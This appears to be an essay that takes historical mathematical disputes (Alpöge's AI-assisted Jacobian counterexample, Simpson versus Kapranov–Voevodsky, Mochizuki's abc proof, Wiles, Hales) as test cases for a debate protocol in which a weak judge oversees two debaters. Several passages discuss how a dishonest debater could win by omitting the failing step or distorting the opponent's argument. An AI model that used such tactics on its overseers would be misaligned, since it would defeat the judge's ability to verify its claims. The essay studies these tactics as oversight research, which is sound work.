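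He had already seen the answer and took his starting polynomial from it. He had long known the simpler x + x²y, which has some of the same properties but cannot work in two variables. He first thought that extending it to three variables was "too much to hope for", but the extension works.

Counterexamples were plentiful once people knew where to look. Gao's *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) dates an infinite family by A. Gallagher to 20 July and a geometric explanation by David Speyer to 23 July. It also gives its own examples in every dimension above two, in which a typical point can have as many preimages as you like. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line whose complement is affine space* (2026) contains an even earlier explanation, which Andy Jiang posted one day after Alpöge and had also found using AI. I think the best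 explanation for the delay is that hardly anyone was looking among maps of moderate degree in three variables, and that those who might have looked there expected to fail.

### Finding and checking before a judge

Alpöge's map is close to ideal evidence for a weak judge. Suppose Alice defends the conjecture for three variables and Bob presents the map. The judge evaluates it at two of the three points, which takes a few minutes. If Alice disputes the determinant, the judge can pick x, y and z at random from the whole numbers between 1 and 1,800 and calculate the determinant there, without expanding it. If it were not −2 everywhere, the chance of getting −2 at such a point would be at most 1%, because a nonzero polynomial of degree 18 can be zero at no more than 18 in 1,800 of the points.

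The number 16 is less convenient for a judge. School algebra is enough to confirm the factorisation, but the judge must also accept the four-line argument from class field theory to conclude that Grunwald's theorem is false. Alice could concede everything about 16 and still dispute that argument. A judge may need a good deal of theory to see that even a short counterexample contradicts the claim.

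None of this makes the map easier to find. Alpöge's announcement did not explain how Fable found it, so outsiders don't know how much computation the search took or how many attempts failed. This difficulty does not matter in the theorem about ideal debate, because Bob has unlimited computing power and finds a counterexample whenever one exists. If he has none, the claim is true. A judge who reasoned this way about human debaters between 1939 and 2026 would have ruled for the Jacobian conjecture every time, even though it is false.

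Under the three-step protocol, Bob could have beaten Segre's proofs by pointing to their gaps, as Vitushkin did, without knowing a counterexample. But in the two-variable case, Alice may have a true claim and no sound proof, like a defender of the four-colour theorem before 1976.

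## Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem: a refutation that named no faulty step

Other people had checked Alpöge's map within a day of his announcement. In 1998, Carlos Simpson published a counterexample to a theorem by Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky about describing shapes with algebra. His counterexample was the sphere, the surface of an ordinary ball. It was much harder to judge than Alpöge's map, because Simpson needed a research paper to show that the sphere contradicts the theorem, and he could not say which step of the original proof was wrong. Voevodsky continued to believe the theorem for another fifteen years.

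### What the theorem claimed

Two shapes have the same homotopy type if you can continuously deform one into the other. The deformation may squash a solid ball to a point. A solid ring has the same homotopy type as a circle, but not as a ball.

In the 1980s Alexander Grothendieck suggested a way to describe homotopy types with algebra. The description starts with the points of a shape and the paths between them. It then adds any deformations between paths with the same ends, any deformations between those deformations, and so on forever. You can join paths end to end, and deformations too. Mathematicians call the resulting structure an ∞-groupoid.

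Its rules are awkward. If every path takes one minute, joining two paths means running each at double speed. In (ab)c, c takes half a minute, while a and b take a quarter of a minute each. In a(bc), a takes half a minute, while b and c take a quarter each. The route is the same but the timing differs, so these are different paths, although each can be deformed into the other. Rules such as (ab)c = a(bc) hold only up to deformation in a weak ∞-groupoid, but they are exact equations in a strict one, which makes them much easier to work with.

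Kapranov and Voevodsky (1991), in *∞-groupoids and homotopy types*, claimed that strict ∞-groupoids can describe every homotopy type. They started from the known trick of letting paths have different lengths. Joining a two-minute path to a three-minute path then gives a five-minute path, and joining three paths in order gives exactly the same result whichever adjacent pair is joined first. In higher dimensions they replaced paths with diagrams glued together from smaller pieces. They left only inverses weak, so a path followed by its reverse need not equal standing still but must deform into it. They knew from work by Ronald Brown and Philip Higgins that strict structures with exact inverses miss some homotopy types, and they expected weak inverses to fix this.

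### Simpson's argument

Picture a square sheet placed in a shape so that its whole edge lands on one point x. We can join two such sheets, a and b, side by side or one above the other. Let e be the sheet that stays at x throughout, so that joining e to another sheet changes nothing. In a strict structure, four sheets in a two-by-two grid give exactly the same result whether we join the rows first or the columns first. This has a surprising consequence:

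1. Put a and e in the top row, and e and b in the bottom row. Joining the rows first gives a above b. Joining the columns first gives a to the left of b.
2. Put e and a in the top row, and b and e in the bottom row. Joining the rows first again gives a above b. Joining the columns first gives b to the left of a.
3. So a to the left of b equals b to the left of a.

In a real shape, we swap the two sheets by sliding them past each other, either clockwise or anticlockwise. In a strict structure these two swaps are the same, because the arrangements before and after are already equal. They can differ on the sphere. If the sheets a and b each wrap once around it, a clockwise swap followed by an anticlockwise swap run backwards carries one sheet all the way round the other, and no deformation cancels that motion.

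Simpson's *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids* turned this into a proof by contradiction. If a strict structure described the sphere, exact swapping would give a map from an equivalent structure to a simpler one that keeps all the three-dimensional information and nothing else. Translated back into shapes, the map would give a nonzero element of the sphere's third cohomology group, which detects three-dimensional features. But the sphere is a two-dimensional surface, so this group contains only zero.

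Simpson wrote that the phenomenon was well known, and cited negative results by Brown, Higgins and Clemens Berger, among others. But those results did not clearly apply to Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem, because Kapranov and Voevodsky had their own way of turning algebraic structures into shapes. Simpson's result covers any such method that preserves homotopy groups, which record the ways of wrapping spheres of each dimension around a shape.

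He concluded that if two of the 1991 paper's propositions about homotopy groups are true, its main result is false. He did not say which line of the paper failed. The closest he came was a remark that the argument is "unclear on the question of identity elements", such as e. He thought it probably proved a similar theorem in which identity elements are weak, though he had not checked. nLab's *Simpson's conjecture* adds that, because his conclusion was conditional, the 1991 construction might still produce every homotopy type if one of those two propositions is false.

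### Fifteen years without a verdict

In *Univalent Foundations*, the slides for a lecture in Princeton, Voevodsky (2014) explained why he had not accepted Simpson's counterexample. He and Kapranov had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it did not apply. Since Simpson had given a counterexample but had not identified a faulty step, the mistake could have been in either paper. *Weak identity arrows in higher categories* likewise reports that Simpson concluded that one of the two papers must contain an error.

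The other reason was reputation, since Kapranov and Voevodsky were both well known by 1998. According to Voevodsky, other researchers doubted the theorem enough to stop using it, but nobody challenged him or Kapranov about it.

The question was still unsettled in March 2013, when the mathematician Charles Rezk asked in an online discussion started by Gindi (2013) whether there was any definitive answer about which homotopy types such structures describe. Further evidence against the theorem had appeared by then. *On homotopy types modelized by strict \infty-groupoids* (2012) found that weak inverses add no homotopy types beyond those given by exact inverses for three-dimensional structures in which every loop shrinks to a point, as it does on a sphere. Yet *homotopy type theory*, a description of Voevodsky's research programme written in 2010 or later, still credits him and Kapranov with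 proving Grothendieck's conjecture.

In the autumn of 2013, Voevodsky accepted that the theorem was false. Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren’t What They Used to Be* (2015) reports that he had gone through the details for years without much progress before he confirmed the error. He called the theorem "plainly wrong" and said it held in all the difficult cases but failed in the simple one, which he and Kapranov had never bothered to check. He added a warning to his list of publications.

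### The faulty sentence

Other mathematicians could not tell from Voevodsky's change of mind where the proof failed. Four years later, in *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017), Simon Henry wrote that as far as he knew this was still unclear. He suspected the proof of Lemma 3.4, which seems to assume that gluing two permitted diagrams together always gives another permitted diagram. Diagrams in the 1991 proof are not allowed to contain loops, but gluing two of them together can create one. *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture* (2018) concludes that the main problem was underestimating how complicated such diagrams can be. Kapranov and Voevodsky had called the definitions "very cumbersome" and said that their subtleties would play no essential role.

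Hadzihasanovic (2020), in *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories*, traced the fatal mistake to one sentence in the proof of the same lemma. The sentence, which begins "Therefore there exists a sequence of 'elementary' transformations", claims that such a sequence connects two diagrams that represent the same element of the strict structure. The two swaps on the sphere refute this claim, because they represent the same element but no such sequence connects them. The counterexample to this step therefore relies on the same fact about the sphere as Simpson's counterexample to the theorem.

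It took 22 years to get from Simpson's counterexample to this one, partly because the original proof is so brief. The argument for Lemma 3.4 takes up about a third of a page. Elsewhere Kapranov and Voevodsky call a proof "obvious", say it is similar to the previous one, or leave it to the reader. Simpson had to write out one of the missing proofs himself. In the online discussion *Homotopy hypothesis*, Hadzihasanovic (2020) quotes Joachim Kock, who had worked for several years on Simpson's proposed repair of the theorem, as saying that he had never got deep enough into the proof to understand what went wrong.

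### Why readers missed other errors

Voevodsky had two more examples, both from motivic cohomology, a theory that applies ideas from the study of shapes to the solutions of polynomial equations. Spencer Bloch's 1986 paper relied on a moving lemma, which lets mathematicians shift geometric objects into positions where they intersect properly. Andrei Suslin found a mistake in the proof soon after publication, which left almost all of the paper's claims without support. A new proof appeared in 1993. It replaced one paragraph with 30 pages, and mathematicians took many more years to accept it.

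Meanwhile Voevodsky, Suslin and Eric Friedlander had avoided Bloch's lemma by relying on a paper about presheaves with transfers that Voevodsky wrote in 1992–93. A key lemma in that paper was also false as stated. Several groups studied the paper in seminars from 1993 onwards and used it in their work without noticing the error. Voevodsky discovered it only in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. He proved a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications, and published the correction in 2006.

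Voevodsky thought this happened because readers hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust the author and the argument looks like others they know to be correct. The seminar groups fit this explanation, since they were reading the paper to use it, whereas Deligne was doing roughly what a debate protocol rewards Bob for doing.

The false lemma, rather than Simpson's paper, first led Voevodsky towards formal proof. Around 2000 he was working on new higher-dimensional structures and worried that nobody would catch his mistakes, because errors in much simpler arguments had taken years to find. He looked for a practical proof checker and found none. He later named Simpson as one of the very few mathematicians then trying to advance such software. *Univalent Foundations and Applied Mathematics* (Rodin, 2022) translates a 2012 interview in which Voevodsky predicted that papers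 would become too difficult to check in detail and that errors would accumulate. He started univalent foundations, a project that rebuilds mathematics with homotopy types as its basic objects so that a computer can check proofs about them more directly. By 2014 he was using a proof checker in his research. He told Nautilus that the error he confirmed in 2013 was "like a little present" because it strengthened his case.

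### Two opposing proofs before a judge

Suppose Alice defends the 1991 theorem with its original proof, under the three-step protocol. Bob has Simpson's paper, but he must name a faulty line and doesn't know one, so he probably loses. The judge could then reverse the roles. Bob presents Simpson's proof that the theorem is false, and Alice has to name a faulty line. She can't, because there is none. Each side has won with its own proof. The judge knows that one of the proofs is wrong but can't tell which from the debates.

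Finding the faulty step would break the tie if both sides accepted the finding. (In the dispute over the abc conjecture, critics did name a step, and its author rejected their objection.) The judge could help by making Alice apply her proof to the sphere. Bob would show her the two swaps and ask for the sequence of transformations that should exist by Lemma 3.4. She could not produce it, so the counterexample to the theorem would lead to the faulty step. But Bob has to know which two diagrams to ask about, and Alice has to write out in full a proof that originally skipped this detail.

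Simpson's argument was longer by page count than Kapranov and Voevodsky's, so the judge could not have favoured it for being shorter and having fewer places for an error. The 1991 paper has 18 pages, while nLab quotes a passage from page 27 of Simpson's. Simpson's central idea is short, but he wrote out many details that Kapranov and Voevodsky had left to their readers. Rewarding brevity would also be risky in a debate, because a dishonest debater can always shorten an argument by leaving out the step that fails.

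A better version of the reply is that the judge had to take less on trust from Simpson, who gave his steps in full and whose conclusion agreed with earlier results by other people. Specialists seem to have weighed the evidence this way. They stopped using the theorem, and in 2017 Henry wrote that most people accepted Simpson's side, although he knew of nobody who had located the error. A judge who could weigh such evidence would have had good reason to favour Simpson in 1998, but the three-step protocol does not allow this because the judge sees only the line being ruled on.

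## The abc conjecture since 2012: experts who met and still disagree

Voevodsky could put off accepting Simpson's counterexample partly because Simpson had not named a faulty step. In the dispute over the abc conjecture, the critics did name one. The German mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix discussed the step with the proof's author, Shinichi Mochizuki, for five days in March 2018. They could not agree on whether it is wrong, or even on what it means. Eight years later, a team preparing the proof for a proof checker got stuck at the same step.

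### The conjecture

Take positive whole numbers a, b and c with a + b = c and no common factor, and let d be the product of the different primes that divide them. Usually d is much larger than c. For 14 + 15 = 29, the primes are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 29, so d is 6,090. An unusual case is

2 + 3¹⁰ × 109 = 23⁵

Here c is 6,436,343, but the only primes are 2, 3, 23 and 109, so d is just 15,042. That makes c about d^1.63.

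David Masser and Joseph Oesterlé proposed the abc conjecture in 1985. It states that for every ε > 0, only finitely many such triples have c > d^(1+ε). The triple above is one of them when ε is 0.6. A smaller ε allows more triples, but still finitely many if the conjecture is true. When ε is 0, there are infinitely many. For example, the sums 1 + 8 = 9, 1 + 80 = 81 and 1 + 6,560 = 6,561, with d = 6, 30 and 1,230, begin an infinite sequence in which each c is the square of the one before and d is always less than c.

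The abc conjecture allows finitely many exceptions, so no single triple can refute it. Alpöge refuted the Jacobian conjecture with one map and three points, but anyone who doubts a claimed proof of the abc conjecture has to find fault with its steps.

### Five years without an objection

Mochizuki, who works at Kyoto University's Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences, posted four papers on his website in August 2012. They develop what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT, and end with a claimed proof of the conjecture. They take up 719 pages in the journal that later published them.

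Few people could follow Mochizuki's papers on inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). In *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, O'Neil (November 2012) wrote that an argument becomes a proof only when it convinces other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's job. A 2015 workshop in Oxford brought together many specialists who had never studied IUT, but it produced no breakthrough. Quanta Magazine (2018) reported that by December 2017 the number theorist Brian Conrad knew of nobody outside Mochizuki's circle who would say, even off the record, that they were confident the proof was complete. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago explained that so few people objected in public because they could not point to a definite error.

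Under the three-step protocol, Mochizuki would have been winning all this time, because nobody had named a line.

### What depends on Corollary 3.12

The disputed step is in the third paper, near the end of the proof of Corollary 3.12. The corollary is an inequality between two real numbers, and Scholze and Stix outline in *Why abc is still a conjecture* how the rest of the argument follows from it. That argument turns a triple into an elliptic curve, a curve given by a cubic equation, and attaches two numbers to the curve. The height h plays the role of log c, and D plays the role of log d. The goal is to show that h is at most slightly larger than D.

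The proof also uses a large prime number ℓ. The arithmetic is easier to follow with ℓ = 13, although the real argument needs a much larger prime and has error terms, which I leave out here:

1. For each j from 1 to 6, which is (ℓ − 1)/2, calculate jD − j² × 3h/13.
2. Average the six results. The average of j is 3.5, and the average of j² is 91/6. Since 91/6 × 3/13 = 3.5, the result is 3.5D − 3.5h.
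3. By Corollary 3.12, this average is at least −3h/13.
4. So 3.5h − 3h/13 is at most 3.5D, which means that h is at most about 1.07 times D.

As ℓ grows, 1.07 gets closer to 1, and the abc conjecture follows.

Scholze and Stix argue that Mochizuki's reasoning does not justify the factor j² in the first line. Without that factor, the average is 3.5D − 3h/13. The corollary then gives only 0 ≤ 3.5D, which is true but puts no limit on h.

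### Five days in Kyoto

Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi defended the proof. Scholze and Stix objected to the sentence in Step (xi) that draws the inequality. It begins "If one interprets the above discussion in terms of the notation introduced", so it rests on everything before it. By their account, the exchange went like this:

1. Scholze and Stix proposed simplifications. The proof uses many copies of the same data, and they treated the copies as one object unless they saw a reason to keep them apart.
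2. Mochizuki accepted some of these simplifications and rejected others, but could not convince them that the rejected ones did any harm.
3. At the end of the fourth day, they drew a diagram of all the copies of the real numbers in the argument and said that no consistent way of matching them keeps the factor j².
4. On the fifth day, Mochizuki answered that the diagram is consistent up to a certain amount of blurring. They thought the blurring would have to be so large that the inequality became useless.

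They concluded that there was no proof and that small changes would not produce one.

Scholze and Stix wrote that Mochizuki had agreed that they understood the substance of the theory well. Mochizuki (2018), in *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)*, denied agreeing to this and said that they had understood limited portions and completely misunderstood others. He also wrote that his proof never matches the copies in the way their diagram requires, so whether the diagram is consistent is irrelevant. Scholze and Stix had reported that he gave a different answer on the fifth day.

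### Two copies of the same numbers

Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, gives a simplified picture of why he needs copies. It uses two copies of the whole numbers, A and B, and links each number x in B to its Nth power in A. With N = 2, 3 in B is linked to 9 in A.

The link preserves multiplication but not addition. In B, 2 × 3 = 6, and the partners of 2, 3 and 6 in A are 4, 9 and 36, with 4 × 9 = 36. But 2 + 3 = 5 in B, and the partner of 5 in A is 25, while 4 + 9 = 13.

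Taking the Nth power of a number multiplies its logarithm by N. Mochizuki's Theorem 3.11 is supposed to describe parts of both copies inside a common container, with some blurring. Suppose this shows that multiplying the height h by N changes it by at most a small error E. Then Nh is at most h + E, so h is at most E/(N − 1). In the full theory, the powers j² take the place of N.

Scholze and Stix's objection also works in this small picture. The logarithm of 3 is about 1.10 and the logarithm of 9 is about 2.20, and the link treats 3 in B and 9 in A as partners. We need a common scale to compare their sizes. If we halve the scale in A, both measure 1.10 and everything is consistent, but the factor of 2 disappears. If A keeps its ordinary scale, going from B to A by the link and back by the ordinary identification of the two scales doubles every number, which is a contradiction. Scholze and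 Stix say that blurring can hide this contradiction only if the blurring is about as large as the factor itself.

Mochizuki replies that the contradiction comes from identifying A with B, which he never does. Both objects go into the container, which has a single way of measuring size. He adds that you can get a contradiction out of any argument by confusing objects it keeps apart, and that such a contradiction does not reveal a gap.

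He is right that removing labels can create false contradictions. If you glue two copies of the number line together by matching each nonzero number x in the first to 1/x in the second, you get a circle, and nothing about it is contradictory. But anyone who forgot which copy each number came from would conclude that 2 = ½.

The example supports the gluing but not the conclusion that Mochizuki draws from it. Corollary 3.12 compares two ordinary real numbers, so he has to put both on the same scale. Theorem 3.11 is supposed to allow this, but the two sides also read that theorem in opposite ways. Scholze and Stix say that their simplifications make it trivial rather than false, and they take this as a sign that it could never have supplied the missing factor. If Mochizuki is right, it became trivial because they removed the part that mattered.

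Neither side proved its view of the simplifications. Scholze and Stix wrote that they were certain their objection would still hold if they restored all the details, but they did not restore them. Mochizuki asked for a proof that it would and did not get one. But his own explanations had not convinced Scholze and Stix, two capable readers who had a week to question him.

### Publication without agreement

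Scholze told Quanta Magazine in 2018 that the conjecture was still open and that anybody had a chance of proving it. Two years later, two of Mochizuki's colleagues announced that their institute's journal had accepted his four papers. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor, though a committee without him handled the papers. In *Latest on abc*, the blogger Peter Woit called it unheard of for a major journal to publish such a proof while experts publicly maintain that it is flawed. Scholze said his judgment had not changed.

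Referees can act as judges only if other people can see their reasons. Woit reported in *Why the Szpiro Conjecture is Still a Conjecture* that, from what he had heard, the editors knew of the objections and did not plan to reveal which counter-arguments they had considered. Mochizuki's papers appeared in 2021, and Scholze wrote in a review that they did not address his concerns. nLab, the online reference work, lists Corollary 3.12 as a conjecture and describes Mochizuki's proof as incorrect.

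### Joshi's third position

Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, thinks both sides are wrong. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) says the proof needs many different versions of arithmetic, which Mochizuki calls arithmetic holomorphic structures. According to Joshi, Mochizuki asserted that these structures exist but never proved it, and Scholze and Stix noticed the problem but wrongly concluded that the structures cannot exist.

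Joshi says that he has constructed them using perfectoid fields, number systems from a theory that Scholze himself introduced. He rejects Scholze and Stix's main argument, arguing that the link does carry the factor j². He also rejects Mochizuki's 2022 comparison with gluing constructions like the circle above, arguing that it assumes distinct structures exist. He concludes that his papers and Mochizuki's together prove the abc conjecture.

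This has not brought the sides closer. Joshi sent a version of one of his papers to Mochizuki and Scholze in November 2024. In his October 2025 *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, Mochizuki dismissed a series of preprints, evidently Joshi's, by comparing them to the hallucinations of language models. He also objected that their author had published no journal papers in the two fields they draw on. He did not identify a mistake in Joshi's construction in either remark.

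Most of that report responds to an article by the writer James Douglas Boyd, who had argued that the contradiction appears as soon as one removes the labels. Mochizuki answered that IUT had passed peer review, but Scholze and Stix's manuscript had not appeared in any journal. He wrote that they had refused many offers to discuss it further. He also quoted the European Mathematical Society's code of practice, under which mathematicians should announce potential theorems only when they can supply full details in good time. He said this rule obliged his critics to prove that their simplified theory has some logical connection with his. O'Neil had used much the same principle in 2012 to argue that Mochizuki owed everyone else an explanation.

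### The attempt to formalise the step

In March 2026, ZEN University in Japan announced Project LANA, short for "Lean for ANAbelian geometry", which had been running in secret since autumn 2023. According to *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA for Computer-Assisted Verification* (2026), the project aims to build a library of Mochizuki's field, anabelian geometry, in the proof checker Lean and to use Lean to verify IUT. Fumiharu Kato leads the project. Its five core members include Hoshi, who had defended the proof in Kyoto, as well as Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who had led the successful formalisation of a difficult theorem of Scholze's.

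The team spent more than a year trying to understand the theory before they could translate it. In ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026), Topaz says that they kept returning to one point from different directions. They could eventually describe it precisely enough to write it in Lean, but could not get past it. Hoshi, who had the job of explaining IUT to the others, says the trouble is the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. He says that many members still feel there is an insurmountable wall there, and he regrets not having explained it well enough.

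Another core member, Kiran Kedlaya, thinks the 2018 manuscript did not show an inconsistency and that the appearance of one came from a miscommunication. He regards the proof as unresolved rather than refuted. He also says the widespread belief in a fundamental inconsistency was one reason other mathematicians stopped working through the theory.

In his progress report of April 2026, Mochizuki gives a different purpose for using Lean. He considers the logic of the disputed part simple and wants a machine-readable record of it mainly to communicate with other mathematicians. He describes a vicious circle in which insiders say that the logic is simple, and outsiders feel insulted or cannot believe that so much could follow from so little. The insiders then tell them to study the papers, which nobody wants to do without first seeing a clear summary.

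His plan has five stages, and the fourth alone covers 17 earlier papers. The first stage is the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. He inserts an intermediate statement, "Theorem 3.11.5", which is not in the original papers, and says that his group has written skeletal Lean code for the part from there to the corollary. He believes this code records the logic in a form that nobody can deny, but says that it is not yet detailed enough to release and that readers need to understand the basic set-up of IUT to benefit from it. Lean can only confirm that a conclusion follows from the assumptions in the code. Until the code is public, outsiders cannot tell whether it proves the disputed comparison or includes it among those assumptions.

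LANA presented an interim report on 17 July 2026. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), the team found two things that the original papers do not clearly explain. One is why two ways of calculating the size of the object that Mochizuki's link matches with the powers must be "tautologically equivalent". The other is how to tell which of several possible outputs of Mochizuki's algorithm matches the input data. The team suspended judgment. It does not rule out a gap, but it allows that its members may not understand the theory deeply enough.

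Woit was less patient, writing in *Various and Sundry* that LANA had found a precise gap where Scholze and Stix had reported a problem in 2018, and was for some reason calling it a wall. The agreement about the location is good evidence that the papers leave something important unexplained there. It is weaker evidence that nobody can explain it, and LANA was right to distinguish the two claims.

### Enriques and Severi

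Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi, two leading Italian geometers, also tried and failed to settle an earlier dispute. They disagreed for decades about the proof of a theorem on algebraic surfaces, which are surfaces defined by polynomial equations. The philosopher Silvia De Toffoli and the mathematician Claudio Fontanari studied the case in *Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics* (2023).

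The theorem is about curves that can move within a surface. Geometers can calculate all the infinitely small displacements that seem possible for a curve. The theorem is that, for suitable curves, every such displacement is the beginning of a real movement. This is not obvious, because a displacement can seem possible when no movement is. For example, if the position t of a curve has to satisfy t² = 0, an infinitely small t seems possible because its square is negligible, but the only real solution is t = 0, so the curve cannot move.

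Enriques and Severi both published proofs of the theorem around 1905, and neither proof was sound. Severi pointed out a gap in Enriques's argument in 1921. Enriques later proposed repairs that relied on curves infinitely close to one another, and Severi rejected them. Poincaré had proved the theorem by other methods in 1910, so they disagreed only about whether Enriques's geometric reasoning was good enough. Geometry at the time had no exact rules for infinitely small displacements that could have settled this.

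Grothendieck's theory of schemes supplied such rules around 1960. It allows nonzero quantities whose square is zero, so geometers could state exactly what a displacement like t is and when it extends to a real movement. David Mumford's 1966 lectures gave a full algebraic proof for surfaces over the complex numbers. Jun-ichi Igusa had shown in 1955 that the theorem can fail in number systems where a prime number counts as zero, and the new methods also explained why. Enriques had died in 1946, so the dispute ended without either man persuading the other.

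Lean could do something similar for IUT by forcing everyone to use the same definitions. But Enriques and Severi were arguing about a theorem they knew to be true, whereas Mochizuki's critics consider the abc conjecture still open.

### A named step without a verdict

Suppose Alice defends Mochizuki's proof and Bob points to the sentence in Step (xi). A judge who reads that sentence alone cannot rule on it, because it refers to "the above discussion". The judge can ask Alice to write out what the sentence relies on, as Mochizuki began to do when he inserted Theorem 3.11.5. Bob can then choose a smaller step to dispute.

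Bob will probably want to restate that step in simpler terms, because a judge with little time needs a short objection, and his is short only if he treats many copies as one. Alice replies that he has refuted a different argument. The judge has to decide whether Bob's version is faithful to hers, which may be as hard as judging the original proof. If Alice can veto any restatement, she can block every objection, but if she can't, Bob can win by distorting her argument.

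A fairer rule would let Alice reject a simplification only by naming a step that works in her version and fails in Bob's. Mochizuki partly did this in 2018, when he wrote that his algorithms cannot be applied once the copies are identified in the way Scholze and Stix proposed. The judge could have asked both sides about that narrower claim, but would still have needed to know a good deal of IUT to understand the answers.

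The rules must also specify who wins if the judge remains unsure. Under the three-step protocol, Bob has to show that a line is wrong, so Alice would win, because LANA has not found that the disputed line is wrong. If Alice instead had to show that each line follows, she would lose, because LANA could not see why this one does. Putting the burden on Alice is safer when a false proof would do harm, but an honest debater with a sound argument would then lose whenever the judge couldn't follow it.

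Mochizuki and his critics never agreed on a judge either. The journal that accepted the papers belonged to Mochizuki's own institute, and its decision did not change Scholze's mind. LANA comes closer to being a judge both sides could accept, because its team includes Hoshi as well as people who have worked on Scholze's mathematics. Neither side could easily dismiss a complete proof in Lean if its definitions matched those in the papers. But somebody has to write down what the disputed step means before Lean can check it.

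## Fermat's Last Theorem and the Kepler conjecture: what referees and proof checkers can certify

Scholze and Stix questioned Mochizuki for five days without convincing him that his proof was wrong. In the summer of 1993, a referee questioned Andrew Wiles for two months about his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Wiles came to agree that a step was missing. About a year later, he and a former student found a way to complete the proof without that step.

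The review of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack equal spheres, was less conclusive. Hales announced the proof in 1998, and after four years of study its twelve referees were nearly certain that it was right but could not certify it. He and his collaborators then used proof-checking software to verify every step, finishing in 2014. AI systems now do similar work in days, but people still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they think it means.

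### The bound Wiles needed

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Suppose it is false, and aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p of at least 5. Then y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ) defines an elliptic curve called a Frey curve.

An elliptic curve is modular if its number of solutions modulo each prime, with finitely many exceptions, follows from the coefficients of a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved that a modular Frey curve would imply the existence of a modular form of a type that does not exist. Wiles therefore set out to prove that every elliptic curve in a class that includes the Frey curves is modular. In outline:

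1. Show that the curve matches a modular form modulo 3. (If 3 does not work for a particular curve, use 5.)
2. Consider all the objects that resemble the curve in certain ways and match the same modular form modulo 3. The curve is one of them, and some of them come from modular forms.
3. Show that all of them come from modular forms, so the curve does too.

Wiles reduced line 3 to a comparison of two numbers. The first is the size of a finite group, the Selmer group, which measures how much room there is for such objects. The second is calculated from the modular forms alone. The first is never smaller than the second, and if they are equal, every such object comes from a modular form. Similarly, if you recognise twelve names on a guest list and can show that the list has at most twelve names, you know everyone on it.

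To get the upper bound, Wiles extended a method of Victor Kolyvagin and Matthias Flach. The method requires an Euler system, a large family of compatible algebraic objects that each restrict the size of the group.

### Katz's questions

Wiles announced the proof in three lectures in Cambridge in June 1993 and submitted a manuscript of about 200 pages. The journal's editor, Barry Mazur, appointed six referees instead of the usual two or three and gave each one chapter. Nick Katz, a colleague of Wiles at Princeton, refereed the third, which contained the upper bound.

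Katz spent July and August going through his chapter line by line with Luc Illusie in Paris. When they did not understand something, Katz emailed Wiles, whose explanation usually settled it. On 23 August Katz asked about the Euler system, but the replies did not satisfy him. Wiles had not shown that the Euler system had everything the bound required. By autumn Wiles had accepted that this was a serious gap, and he acknowledged it publicly in December.

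Katz had already heard this part of the proof and noticed nothing wrong. Wiles had explained it earlier in 1993 in a graduate course at Princeton, where all the students soon dropped out and Katz was the only listener left. A lecturer decides which steps need explaining, whereas a referee can stop at any line. Similarly, seminar groups used Voevodsky's false lemma for years before Deligne checked every step.

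Wiles tried to fill the gap, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes him as close to giving up when he realised that an approach he had discarded could work. That was in September 1994. The repair replaces the Euler system. Wiles and Taylor allowed the objects in line 2 more freedom at carefully chosen extra primes. This enlarges both the full collection and the part that comes from modular forms, in ways that can be compared. With more and more such primes, the comparison gives the missing bound.

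The proof appeared in May 1995. According to Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, it is 129 pages long and took months of painstaking work to verify.

Unlike Bob in the three-step protocol, who has to declare a line wrong and loses if it is right, Katz could ask about a step without claiming it was wrong. He did not know that anything was wrong when he asked about the Euler system. He had also asked about many sound steps, and the only penalty for those questions was the time they took. Bob could look for gaps in the same way if the protocol let him ask for explanations before committing to a line.

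### Packing spheres

Johannes Kepler suggested in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. That arrangement fills π/√18, or about 74.05%, of space. The conjecture is hard to prove because small clusters can be denser. If twelve spheres touch a central one at evenly spaced points, the central sphere fills about 75.5% of the twelve-sided cell around it. Such cells cannot fill space without leaving gaps, so a proof has to show that looser regions always offset the denser ones.

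Wu-Yi Hsiang, a geometer at Berkeley, announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1990 and published it in 1993. Gábor Fejes Tóth, who reviewed the paper, thought many of its key statements had no acceptable proof. Hales published a detailed criticism in 1994. Hsiang defended his argument the following year and published a book-length version in 2001. Most mathematicians regard Hsiang's proof as incomplete, but he never conceded this. His critics could not settle the matter with a counterexample to the conjecture, because the conjecture is true.

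Hales developed a 1953 suggestion by László Fejes Tóth, Gábor's father, that a finite calculation might settle the conjecture. Hales's proof gives each cluster of spheres a score, and a packing denser than Kepler's would have to contain a cluster whose score is too high. Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson used a computer to show that the score stays low enough for each of about 5,000 types of cluster that needed separate treatment, which required solving about 100,000 optimisation problems in all. The proof took up 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

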